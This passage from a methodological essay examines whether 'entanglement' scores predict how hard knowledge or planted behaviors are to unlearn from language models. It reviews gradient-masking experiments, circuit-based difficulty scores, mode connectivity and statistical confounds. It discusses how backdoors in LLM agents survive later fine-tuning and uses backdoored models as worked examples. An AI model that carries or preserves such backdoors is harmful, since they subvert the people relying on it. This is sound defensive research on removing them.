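Wybitul and colleagues made such models by varying how each one learned biology. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same English Wikipedia articles. About 3.7 percent of the text was about biology. To separate this material from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, which other researchers had developed to confine a subject to a chosen part of a network.

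They first set aside a small part of each of the network's 16 layers for biology: one of its 32 attention heads, and 64 of the 4,096 units in its other main component. How the model learned from an article then depended on the subject:

- For every biology article, the model made its predictions as usual, but the researchers set the gradient to zero for all weights outside the biology part. Only the biology part learned from the article.
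- For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched the biology part off while the model made its predictions. The remaining weights had to learn to manage without it.
- For all remaining articles, training was normal and updated every weight.

The masking technique can also serve as an unlearning method if researchers delete the biology part after training. Wybitul and colleagues kept that part because they wanted only to change how entangled the models were. They trained the six models with masking for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training steps.

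More masking separated biology from other subjects, as measured by the Entanglement Score and the two other measures of distance between clouds. As a control, the researchers measured how far apart the models placed two groups of articles that masking had treated alike. One group covered subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, and the other covered more distant subjects, such as history. These groups also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much as biology and the distant subjects did. The researchers suspect this is because medical and chemical articles contain some biology.

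They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. For each method, they ran four to six combinations of settings five times each and kept the best trade-offs between forgetting biology and retaining the distant subjects. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token had fallen by about a third. They measured the damage as the rise in loss on the text the model should retain.

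| Method | How it works | Cost in the most entangled model compared with the least entangled ones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less likely, especially the tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on other text | About 4 times as high |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text while rewarding distance from the original weights | About 1.3 times as high |
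| RMU | Disrupts internal activity on biology text while preserving it on other text | About 4 times as high |

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement in a model causes collateral damage. All six models had the same articles to forget, so they differed in memorization only if masking itself changed it. The comparison also measured the loss of other abilities at a fixed level of removal, which is the outcome that matters most for a claim about entanglement.

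The three methods do not provide equally strong support. Under weight divergence regularization, the uncertainty was large enough that the models' curves overlapped. This method uses no biology text, so of the three it most resembles untargeted training, the subject of the durability hypothesis's main prediction. RMU did so little damage to any model that a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. The model trained with masking for 20 percent of its steps also broke the pattern under RMU, doing about as well as the least entangled models.

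The six models fell into two groups, so they do not establish that removal gets steadily harder as entanglement rises. The largest change in entanglement came between 40 and 60 percent masking, with three models on each side. Under weighted gradient ascent, removal was harder for all three of the more entangled models than for any of the other three. This would happen one time in twenty if the scores were unrelated to the difficulty of removal. The experiment shows that a large difference in entanglement matters, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer could use the score to rank models that differ slightly.

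Masking may also have changed something besides entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it pushes biology knowledge into a small, known set of weights. Knowledge concentrated there might be easier to remove cleanly, even though the unlearning methods had no information about where those weights were. The models also had different losses before unlearning, so a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same share of each model's biology knowledge. And there was apparently only one model at each level of masking, so the five repeated runs measure variation in the unlearning and not in the original training.

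The results for subjects close to biology were less consistent. The unlearning methods did not train on medicine, chemistry or earth science, so nothing protected the models' knowledge of them. Weighted gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the most entangled model as to the least entangled ones. The damage from weight divergence regularization followed the expected order, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The damage from RMU followed no clear order. Wybitul and colleagues think it was too small for them to detect one, but Dolgova and Stich's results would lead us to expect the most damage in neighboring subjects.

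Wybitul and colleagues did not retrain the models afterward to see whether the biology knowledge returned. This omission matters particularly for RMU, because Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge that RMU had apparently removed from a larger model. Biology knowledge may have been easier to suppress in the less entangled models but no easier to erase.

### Scoring single examples

Cheng and colleagues wanted to predict which individual facts a language model would find hard to unlearn. Their score uses an example's circuit, meaning the connections between components that matter most for the model's prediction on that example. To find the circuit, they estimate how much the prediction would change if each connection carried different activity. They then measure how similar the circuit is to two reference circuits, one from examples that are easy to unlearn and one from examples that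 are hard:

difficulty = (1 − E) / ((1 − E) + (1 − H))

E is the circuit's similarity to the easy reference, and H is its similarity to the hard one. If E is 0.6 and H is 0.8, the difficulty is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.67. A score of 0 means the circuit matches the easy reference exactly, and 1 means it matches the hard one.

The formula depends only on the relative sizes of the two differences. Similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 also give 0.67, even though that circuit is nearly identical to both references. A circuit that resembles neither reference will score about 0.5, the same as one that resembles both equally.

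The main test used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors. Its standard forget set has 400 examples. Cheng and colleagues used their score to select an easier set and a harder one, then unlearned each with the same methods and settings. The table shows how thoroughly the model forgot each set (higher is better). Before unlearning, the figure was 22.0.

| Method | Easy set | Standard set | Hard set |
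|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 50.4 | 43.4 | 33.2 |
| NPO | 57.9 | 54.0 | 35.7 |
| SimNPO | 67.3 | 65.5 | 47.9 |
| UNDIAL | 68.6 | 68.3 | 57.9 |
| Average | 61.1 | 57.8 | 43.7 |

On average, forgetting was 14.1 points worse on the hard set than on the standard one and 3.3 points better on the easy set. The score is evidently better at finding hard examples than easy ones. With UNDIAL, forgetting was only 0.3 points better on the easy set.

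Unlearning the hard set also did more damage to what the models were supposed to retain. Their average score on that material was 64.3, compared with 66.7 after unlearning the standard set and 68.0 after the easy one. Because the models forgot less of the hard set, the difference in damage would probably have been larger if the researchers had pushed forgetting to the same level for every set.

### How the circuit score is partly circular

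Cheng and colleagues can compute a new example's score before unlearning, as they say, but they had to run unlearning to build the reference circuits. They ran it on the forget set, then searched for a small group of examples that the model forgot well and another that it still remembered. They repeated the search with five random seeds and kept the examples that appeared every time. A high score therefore means that an example resembles others that have already proved hard to unlearn.

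Cheng and colleagues drew their references from the forget set they were studying. If the examples behind the hard reference also end up in the hard set, the test partly confirms what the search has already found. Taking the references and the test from separate collections of examples would avoid this problem.

Some examples seem to resist several unlearning methods, so the result isn't entirely circular. The search used an objective like GradDiff's, but the hard set also resisted the three other methods, and NPO and SimNPO showed larger drops than GradDiff. When the researchers rebuilt the references with UNDIAL's objective, the new scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the old ones. By contrast, the correlation that Shah and colleagues found changed sign depending on the unlearning method. One possible reason is that GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO all work by making the forgotten answers less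 likely.

It is less clear that the score predicts difficulty because it uses circuits. A much simpler measure of resemblance to known hard examples, such as shared vocabulary, might predict difficulty just as well. Cheng and colleagues ruled out text length as an explanation, since its correlation with the score was −0.02. They also listed the most common words and word pairs in the easy and hard groups and found no common topic in either. But author names dominate the lists of word pairs. "Kalkidan Abera", for instance, appears 20 times in the hard group and is not among the ten most common pairs in the easy one. The groups may therefore differ partly in which authors they cover, and some authors may be harder to make the network forget for reasons unrelated to its structure.

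A high circuit score also doesn't necessarily mean that an example is entangled, because the score compares the example only with other examples to be forgotten, not with the retained material. Cheng and colleagues link the score to entanglement by examining the circuits themselves. Easy examples relied heavily on a few connections, mostly in the early and middle layers, while hard examples spread their reliance over many connections, including more in the later layers. The researchers think these wider circuits are harder to remove without affecting other knowledge, which would fit the extra damage from the hard set. They did not measure how much the hard circuits overlapped with those for retained facts, which is what an entanglement score should capture.

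Cheng and colleagues also compared their score with an earlier measure of difficulty, which rates an example as hard if small random changes to the weights barely alter its likelihood. The correlation between the two was −0.27, so examples rated harder by one measure tended to be rated slightly easier by the other. The measures can't both be good predictors of the same outcome, and finding out which is better would require testing both on the same examples against measured results.

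### Smooth paths between unlearned models

Other work has used the circuit score as if it were an outcome. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) asked whether unlearning is harder when its possible results are poorly connected. They unlearned the same model twice with different random seeds, then measured forgetting at points along a path between the two resulting sets of weights. A barrier is a stretch of the path where forgetting is worse than at either end, and a path without a barrier is called smooth.

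Cheng and Amiri expected easy forget sets to have smoother paths, and tested this on the easy and hard sets selected using the circuit score. The highest barrier was 10.3 on the easy set and 18.5 on the hard set, which also had the larger average barrier. They conclude that smoothness can serve as a proxy for unlearning difficulty.

The evidence for this is thin. The hard set was defined using the circuit score, so any circularity in that score affects this result too. The highest barrier on the standard forget set was 18.1, almost the same as on the hard set, even though forgetting differed by 14.1 points between the two sets in the earlier experiment. The average barrier separated them better, at 4.1 and 6.3.

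The same work also includes a contrary result. Paths became smoother with larger models and larger forget sets, but unlearning became worse. With a model of 1 billion parameters and 1 percent of the data to forget, the highest barrier was 18.1. With 8 billion parameters and 10 percent of the data, it was zero. Cheng and Amiri describe some smooth paths as running between models that had both unlearned badly. A smooth path shows that two unlearning attempts ended in similar places, which can happen whether or not they succeeded.

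Barriers would be of limited use for forecasting because measuring one requires two finished unlearning runs, and by then a developer can check directly how well the model has forgotten. Barriers might still help explain why some forget sets are hard to unlearn, but testing this would require ranking the sets by measured forgetting and damage instead of by another score.

### Survival under training aimed at something else

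All of these experiments removed knowledge deliberately. The durability hypothesis also covers training done for other purposes, and the closest direct evidence on that comes from backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026) reports that backdoors survived harmless fine-tuning better when they were stronger initially and when their gradients agreed more with the gradient of the harmless training.

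## Running a comparison that rules out other explanations

An entanglement score can rank behaviors correctly for the wrong reason. If backdoors that start out stronger, and so last longer, also tend to get higher scores, the score will predict survival even if shared structure has no effect on it. An evaluator needs to plan for explanations like this one before training any models.

### The order of the study

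First, an evaluator builds many pairs of model and behavior in which the possible explanations vary separately. For example, the evaluator could train each of ten behaviors into models from three families, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning, with a short run and a long run of each. That makes 120 models, and every behavior appears in every combination, so no behavior can look durable just because it always got the longer run. But the sample still includes only three families and ten behaviors, so any claim about behaviors in general is based on ten examples.

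Next, the evaluator computes every score and stores the results where the people running the removal training can't see them. Those people make many small decisions, such as which learning rate to use and whether to repeat a run that went wrong, and a single decision can change the result. The October 2026 paper *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* compared two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, on a model that handles images and text. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Someone who knew the scores could unknowingly choose the rate that made the scores look better. It is safer to choose the rate on a few pilot behaviors and leave those out of the final analysis.

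The outcome should be measured on examples that the removal training did not use. The same paper found that models could appear better at both forgetting and retention on the images used for unlearning than on new images of the same things. If the study includes relearning, each case also needs a control model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that in TOFU, a set of facts about invented authors, training on the retained facts alone may teach a model something about the forgotten ones.

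The evaluator then compares the two rankings. Ranks are convenient because they don't depend on the score's units. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs that the score and the outcome put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten behaviors make 45 pairs. If the score and the outcome agree on 34 pairs and disagree on 11, tau is 23/45, or about 0.51. The evaluator excludes pairs whose outcome order is unknown because of censoring.

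The last step is to test the score on behaviors and model families that played no part in choosing it. With 12 layers and three formulas to choose from, the best of the 36 scores may fit the first ten behaviors only by luck. Fresh cases also avoid the circularity that weakened the circuit score. New behaviors and new families are separate tests, because a score might work on new behaviors in Llama models but fail on the original ones in Qwen models.

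### Checkpoints of one run

Researchers can easily get more cases by saving a model at many points while planting a behavior and treating each checkpoint as a separate model, but this makes a study look much larger than it is. Checkpoints from one run share the same starting weights, the same data in the same order and most of their training, so an accident early in the run affects all the later checkpoints.

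Statisticians have a formula for how much information such clustered data contain. If there are n measurements in clusters of m, and measurements from the same cluster have a correlation of r, then for estimating an average they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent measurements. Five runs with 20 checkpoints each give 100 measurements. If r is 0.9, they are worth 100 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 5.5.

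Trends make the problem worse. If the score and the difficulty of removal both rise as planting goes on, they will be highly correlated within every run. But each will be just as highly correlated with the number of training steps, or with anything else that rises over time. The evaluator will have learned only that both change during training, not that the score predicts how hard the behavior is to remove.

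It is better to pick one checkpoint per run by a rule fixed in advance, and to vary the length of planting across separate runs. The other checkpoints are still useful for testing whether a score changes with durability within a single model, provided the analysis uses the number of runs, not the number of checkpoints, as its sample size.

### Rival predictors

A score should beat predictors that are cheaper to obtain. Four of them are especially likely to vary along with entanglement:

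| Rival predictor | How it could make a useless score look good | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial strength | Strong behaviors produce distinctive activity and also take longer to remove | Plant every behavior to the same strength |
| Amount of installation training | Longer training may change both the score and the durability | Vary it separately from strength |
| Full-weight or low-rank installation | Training all the weights may spread a behavior more widely and also make it last | Use both methods for every behavior |
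| Origin in pretraining or late fine-tuning | Pretrained behaviors may overlap with more abilities and also be harder to remove | Compare scores within each origin |

Initial strength is harder to match than it seems, because many planted behaviors appear every time an evaluator tests for them. Suppose one backdoored model gives the hostile phrase with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999999. A small test could easily record 100 percent for both, even though the odds of the phrase are about 10,000 times higher in the second model. Comparing log probabilities instead of rates would reveal the difference.

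Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) had a similar problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, when they tested which properties of an image classifier predict its generalization gap, meaning how much worse it does on new images than on its training images. They trained every network until its training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise that loss could itself have predicted the gap. Even the small differences in loss that remained had a tau of about 0.15 with the gap. An entanglement study should therefore record any differences in behavior strength that remain after matching and include them in the analysis.

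The amount of training used to install a behavior is a rival explanation separate from the behavior's strength, because training can continue long after the behavior reaches full strength. The form of the training text may also matter. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* examined how unlearning depends on whether the model learned a fact from paraphrased descriptions and on whether several facts shared one passage.

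The installation method needs attention because backdoors planted by training all the weights were much more durable than those planted with LoRA. It is also the easiest factor to overcorrect for. Full-weight training might make a behavior durable by tying it to more of the model's other abilities, in which case comparing only behaviors planted the same way would hide part of entanglement's real effect. The same could be true of initial strength, if behaviors that draw on existing abilities become strong more easily. I would report the correlation with and without the correction, but a developer already knows how a behavior was planted, so the entanglement score is useful only to the extent that it adds to that knowledge.

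Correlations alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities. An experiment that changes entanglement directly, like the one by Wybitul and colleagues, is better for this, although the intervention may also change other properties of the model.

### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

A behavior's origin is probably the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Researchers usually plant behaviors by fine-tuning, while the dispositions that worry people may come from pretraining or from extended training after it.

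Older work suggests why late additions might be shallow. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly. One model could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training strings, the second letter always outnumbered the first by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant. Jain and colleagues call this thin addition a wrapper, and found that fine-tuning often produced wrappers and that pruning a few weights or neurons could restore the original ability.

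*Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* argues mathematically that fine-tuned knowledge can be removed with less loss of other knowledge. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Restoring the earlier weights removes whatever the fine-tuning taught and keeps everything the model knew before it, so the smallest possible loss of retained knowledge is zero.

Pretrained knowledge leaves no such earlier model to go back to, so the weights have to move somewhere new. The argument measures knowledge of the target and of everything else with two scores, and then has three steps:

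1. To count as forgotten, the target's score must fall by some amount γ. If that score changes by at most K for each unit of distance the weights move, they must move at least γ/K.
2. The model is already close to its best on the retained knowledge, so moving the weights can improve that score by at most ε per unit of distance, to a first approximation.
3. Moving a distance d in any direction also carries a penalty of at least μd²/2 on the retained score, where μ is a positive constant.

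Putting these together gives

cost to retained knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − εγ/K

which is above zero as long as ε is less than μγ/(2K). If γ is 2, K and μ are 1 and ε is 0.2, the weights must move at least 2 units and the cost is at least 2 − 0.4, or 1.6.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the paper calls a strong assumption. This step says that every direction of movement harms retained knowledge, which is close to assuming that the forgotten knowledge is entangled with the rest. If some weights served only the forgotten fact, changing them would not harm retained knowledge, and the bound would fail. The argument therefore shows what would follow from entanglement, without showing that pretrained knowledge is entangled.

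Removing fine-tuned knowledge does zero damage only relative to the model before fine-tuning, because anything useful that the model learned in the same run disappears too. The minimum possible damage is also a poor guide to the damage a particular removal method does. Restoring the original weights would have deleted every backdoor planted in the Llama models, yet several survived helpfulness training.

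The paper's experiments are consistent with the argument. They paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and fine-tuned two models on the invented material. Under an unlearning method called NPO, the fine-tuned knowledge fell sharply during the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, partly because some methods removed almost nothing and others badly damaged the model. All the training used LoRA, and the paper warns that training all the weights may give different results. Real and invented landmarks may also differ in other ways, such as how well the model had learned them before unlearning began.

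The DUAL benchmark, from *Anatomy of Unlearning* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026), adds evidence from text. It contains 28,600 facts from Wikidata, rated for popularity using Wikipedia links and the judgments of language models. Fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them made forgetting smoother and retention 10 to 50 percent higher. Unlearning directly from a pretrained model was unstable and tended to end in relearning or catastrophic forgetting. This suggests that what a model learned last can matter more than how much training it had in total, which is a little surprising, since one might expect extra training on a fact to make it harder to remove.

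Deeb and Roger's corrected dataset, in which two methods removed nearly all the planted birthdays, is consistent with this. A study that pools pretrained and planted behaviors could therefore find a high correlation between entanglement score and difficulty of removal just because pretrained behaviors score higher and are harder to remove. In a small model, an evaluator could separate the two explanations by mixing examples of a behavior into pretraining for one copy and adding them at the end for another. This would be very expensive for a large model, so the practical alternative is to compare scores only among behaviors with the same origin.

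### A correlation that reverses inside each group

Pooling can be badly misleading. For example, suppose an evaluator plants three behaviors with LoRA and three by training all the weights, then measures the percentage of mathematics ability lost in removing each one.

| Installation method (invented data) | Entanglement scores | Removal costs |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| All weights | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

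Within each group, the correlation is −1, because the behavior with the highest score is always the easiest to remove. The ordinary correlation across all six behaviors is 0.86 only because full-weight training raised both the scores and the difficulty of removal.

Switching to ranks makes the correlation smaller but leaves it positive, which is still the wrong sign. Spearman's correlation for the six behaviors is 0.54. Kendall's tau is 0.2, because the score correctly orders all nine pairs across the two groups but gets all six pairs within groups wrong.

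A simpler check would have caught the problem. Whether a behavior came from LoRA (0) or full-weight training (1) has a correlation of 0.96 with how hard it is to remove. The training method, which the developer already knew, therefore predicts removal difficulty better than the score does. A developer who has already chosen full-weight training and uses the score to find the most durable behavior will pick the least durable one.

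### What happened to localization

Researchers have already tested a similar, seemingly obvious idea that finding where a network stores a fact would show where to edit it.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers located each fact with causal tracing. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then restored the original activity at a few neighboring layers at a time. The layers that bring "Seattle" back carry information about the fact.

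They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, trying different layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer, a rival predictor that requires no tracing, explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success by itself. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

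The researchers who developed ROME had averaged the tracing and editing results separately over many facts, then compared the averages. The averages seemed to support editing early and middle layers, but they concealed the lack of a relationship between tracing and editing results for individual facts. Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, while an edit somewhere else may be able to override it.

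Causal tracing might find the wrong places. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They taught a model the facts to be forgotten by changing only a random tenth of its value vectors, which are parts of a network that researchers believe hold factual information. They then compared two ways of unlearning the facts, one that changed only those vectors and one that changed only a different random tenth.

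Knowing where the knowledge was located made no reliable difference to how well four unlearning methods balanced forgetting and retention on two models. None of the 16 comparisons came close to statistical significance. In a separate test, three existing methods for locating knowledge did worse than choosing vectors at random.

The LACUNA experiments also fixed the location in advance, but the results were more favorable to localization. For email addresses in the smaller model, Boglioni and colleagues measured how well each unlearning method's changes picked out the weights that held the facts, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best ordinary method scored 0.515. A method restricted to the right weights necessarily scored much higher, at 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the restricted method also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. However, one ordinary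 method was equally resistant to leaking numerical details, and another leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

These findings may not conflict, because the two experiments emphasized different outcomes. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention right after unlearning, while the clearest advantage of precision in LACUNA was that fewer facts came back later. The two experiments also used different controls. Lee and colleagues applied the same method to the right location and to a random one of the same size. Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared their informed method with other methods, so some of its advantage could come from how it trains or from changing only a limited set of weights.

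An entanglement score could likewise measure something real about a network but fail to predict the outcome people hoped it would. A control like Lee and colleagues' random region would help detect this. For instance, an evaluator could compute each behavior's score using examples of an unrelated behavior. If these deliberately wrong scores are as good as the real ones at predicting how hard behaviors are to remove, the real scores probably reflect some general property of the model.

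### What happened to measures of generalization

Research on generalization is a closer parallel, because researchers also tried to predict an outcome from a number computed on a network. Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. In their main experiment, they varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values for each, which gives 2,187 combinations.

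They noticed that a measure could succeed by detecting one of the settings. For example, a measure could reveal only a network's depth and rank networks of equal depth at random. Across all their networks, it would have a tau of 0.362 with the generalization gap, which is higher than many serious measures had. So they also computed tau within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. The depth measure's tau then fell to 0.11.

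They also estimated the best score any measure could get by adding a little random noise to the true generalization gaps and treating the result as a measure. Its tau was 0.714 across all networks, but only 0.487 in the controlled comparisons, where the real differences were often small. An entanglement study can find its upper limit by repeating every removal run with a new random seed and checking how well the first set of removal difficulties predicts the second. If that correlation is only 0.6, a measure that scores 0.5 is very good.

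Averaging over controlled comparisons still hides failures. One measure in the study, the Fisher-Rao metric, had an average tau of 0.154, but its tau was −0.553 when only depth varied, so its ranking of which network would generalize better was usually wrong in those comparisons.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argued that a theory should be judged by its worst result, since a good explanation ought to hold under all the conditions it is meant to cover. The team tested 24 measures on pairs of settings that differed in one respect, training ten separate networks for each setting. Some measures did well on average, but every measure had at least one pair of settings for which it always predicted the wrong direction.

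They also discarded comparisons in which the difference in outcome was smaller than the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 comparisons for width. Scoring a measure on differences that are only noise makes a good measure look bad, and can make a bad one look good by luck.

Judging a score by its worst group result is harsh in a small study. A group of three behaviors gives only three pairs to order, and a decent score will sometimes misorder most of them by chance. Dziugaite and colleagues used 100 network pairs for each comparison. With fewer cases, it makes more sense to publish every group's result with its uncertainty, and to treat a clear reversal in any group as something the score's defenders have to explain.

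### Results that would count against a score

The evaluator should write down beforehand which results would count as failure. The most likely failure is that the entanglement score predicts removal difficulty no better than a behavior's initial strength does. To check for this, the evaluator can fit two formulas for removal difficulty on half the behaviors, one using only the rival predictors and the other adding the score. If the second formula does no better on the remaining behaviors, the score adds nothing useful, however strongly it correlated with removal difficulty on its own.

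A sign that flips between model families is worse. If tau is 0.6 in Llama models and −0.3 in Qwen models, the average is positive, but a developer with a third kind of model can't tell which way to read the score. A flip between removal methods, like the one Shah and colleagues found with Harry Potter and the senators, is less damaging if the score's users know which method they will apply. A defender of the measure might explain either kind of flip by how later training uses the shared structure. That hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it requires a new experiment with the direction predicted in advance.

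A correlation that vanished among behaviors installed in the same way, or that appeared in one layer but not in the layers next to it, would also count against a score.

A small study that finds no significant correlation provides little evidence either way. Spearman's correlation has to reach about 0.89 with six behaviors, or about 0.45 with 20, to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.4, a study of 20 behaviors would miss it more often than not, while a study of about 50 would detect it roughly four times in five.
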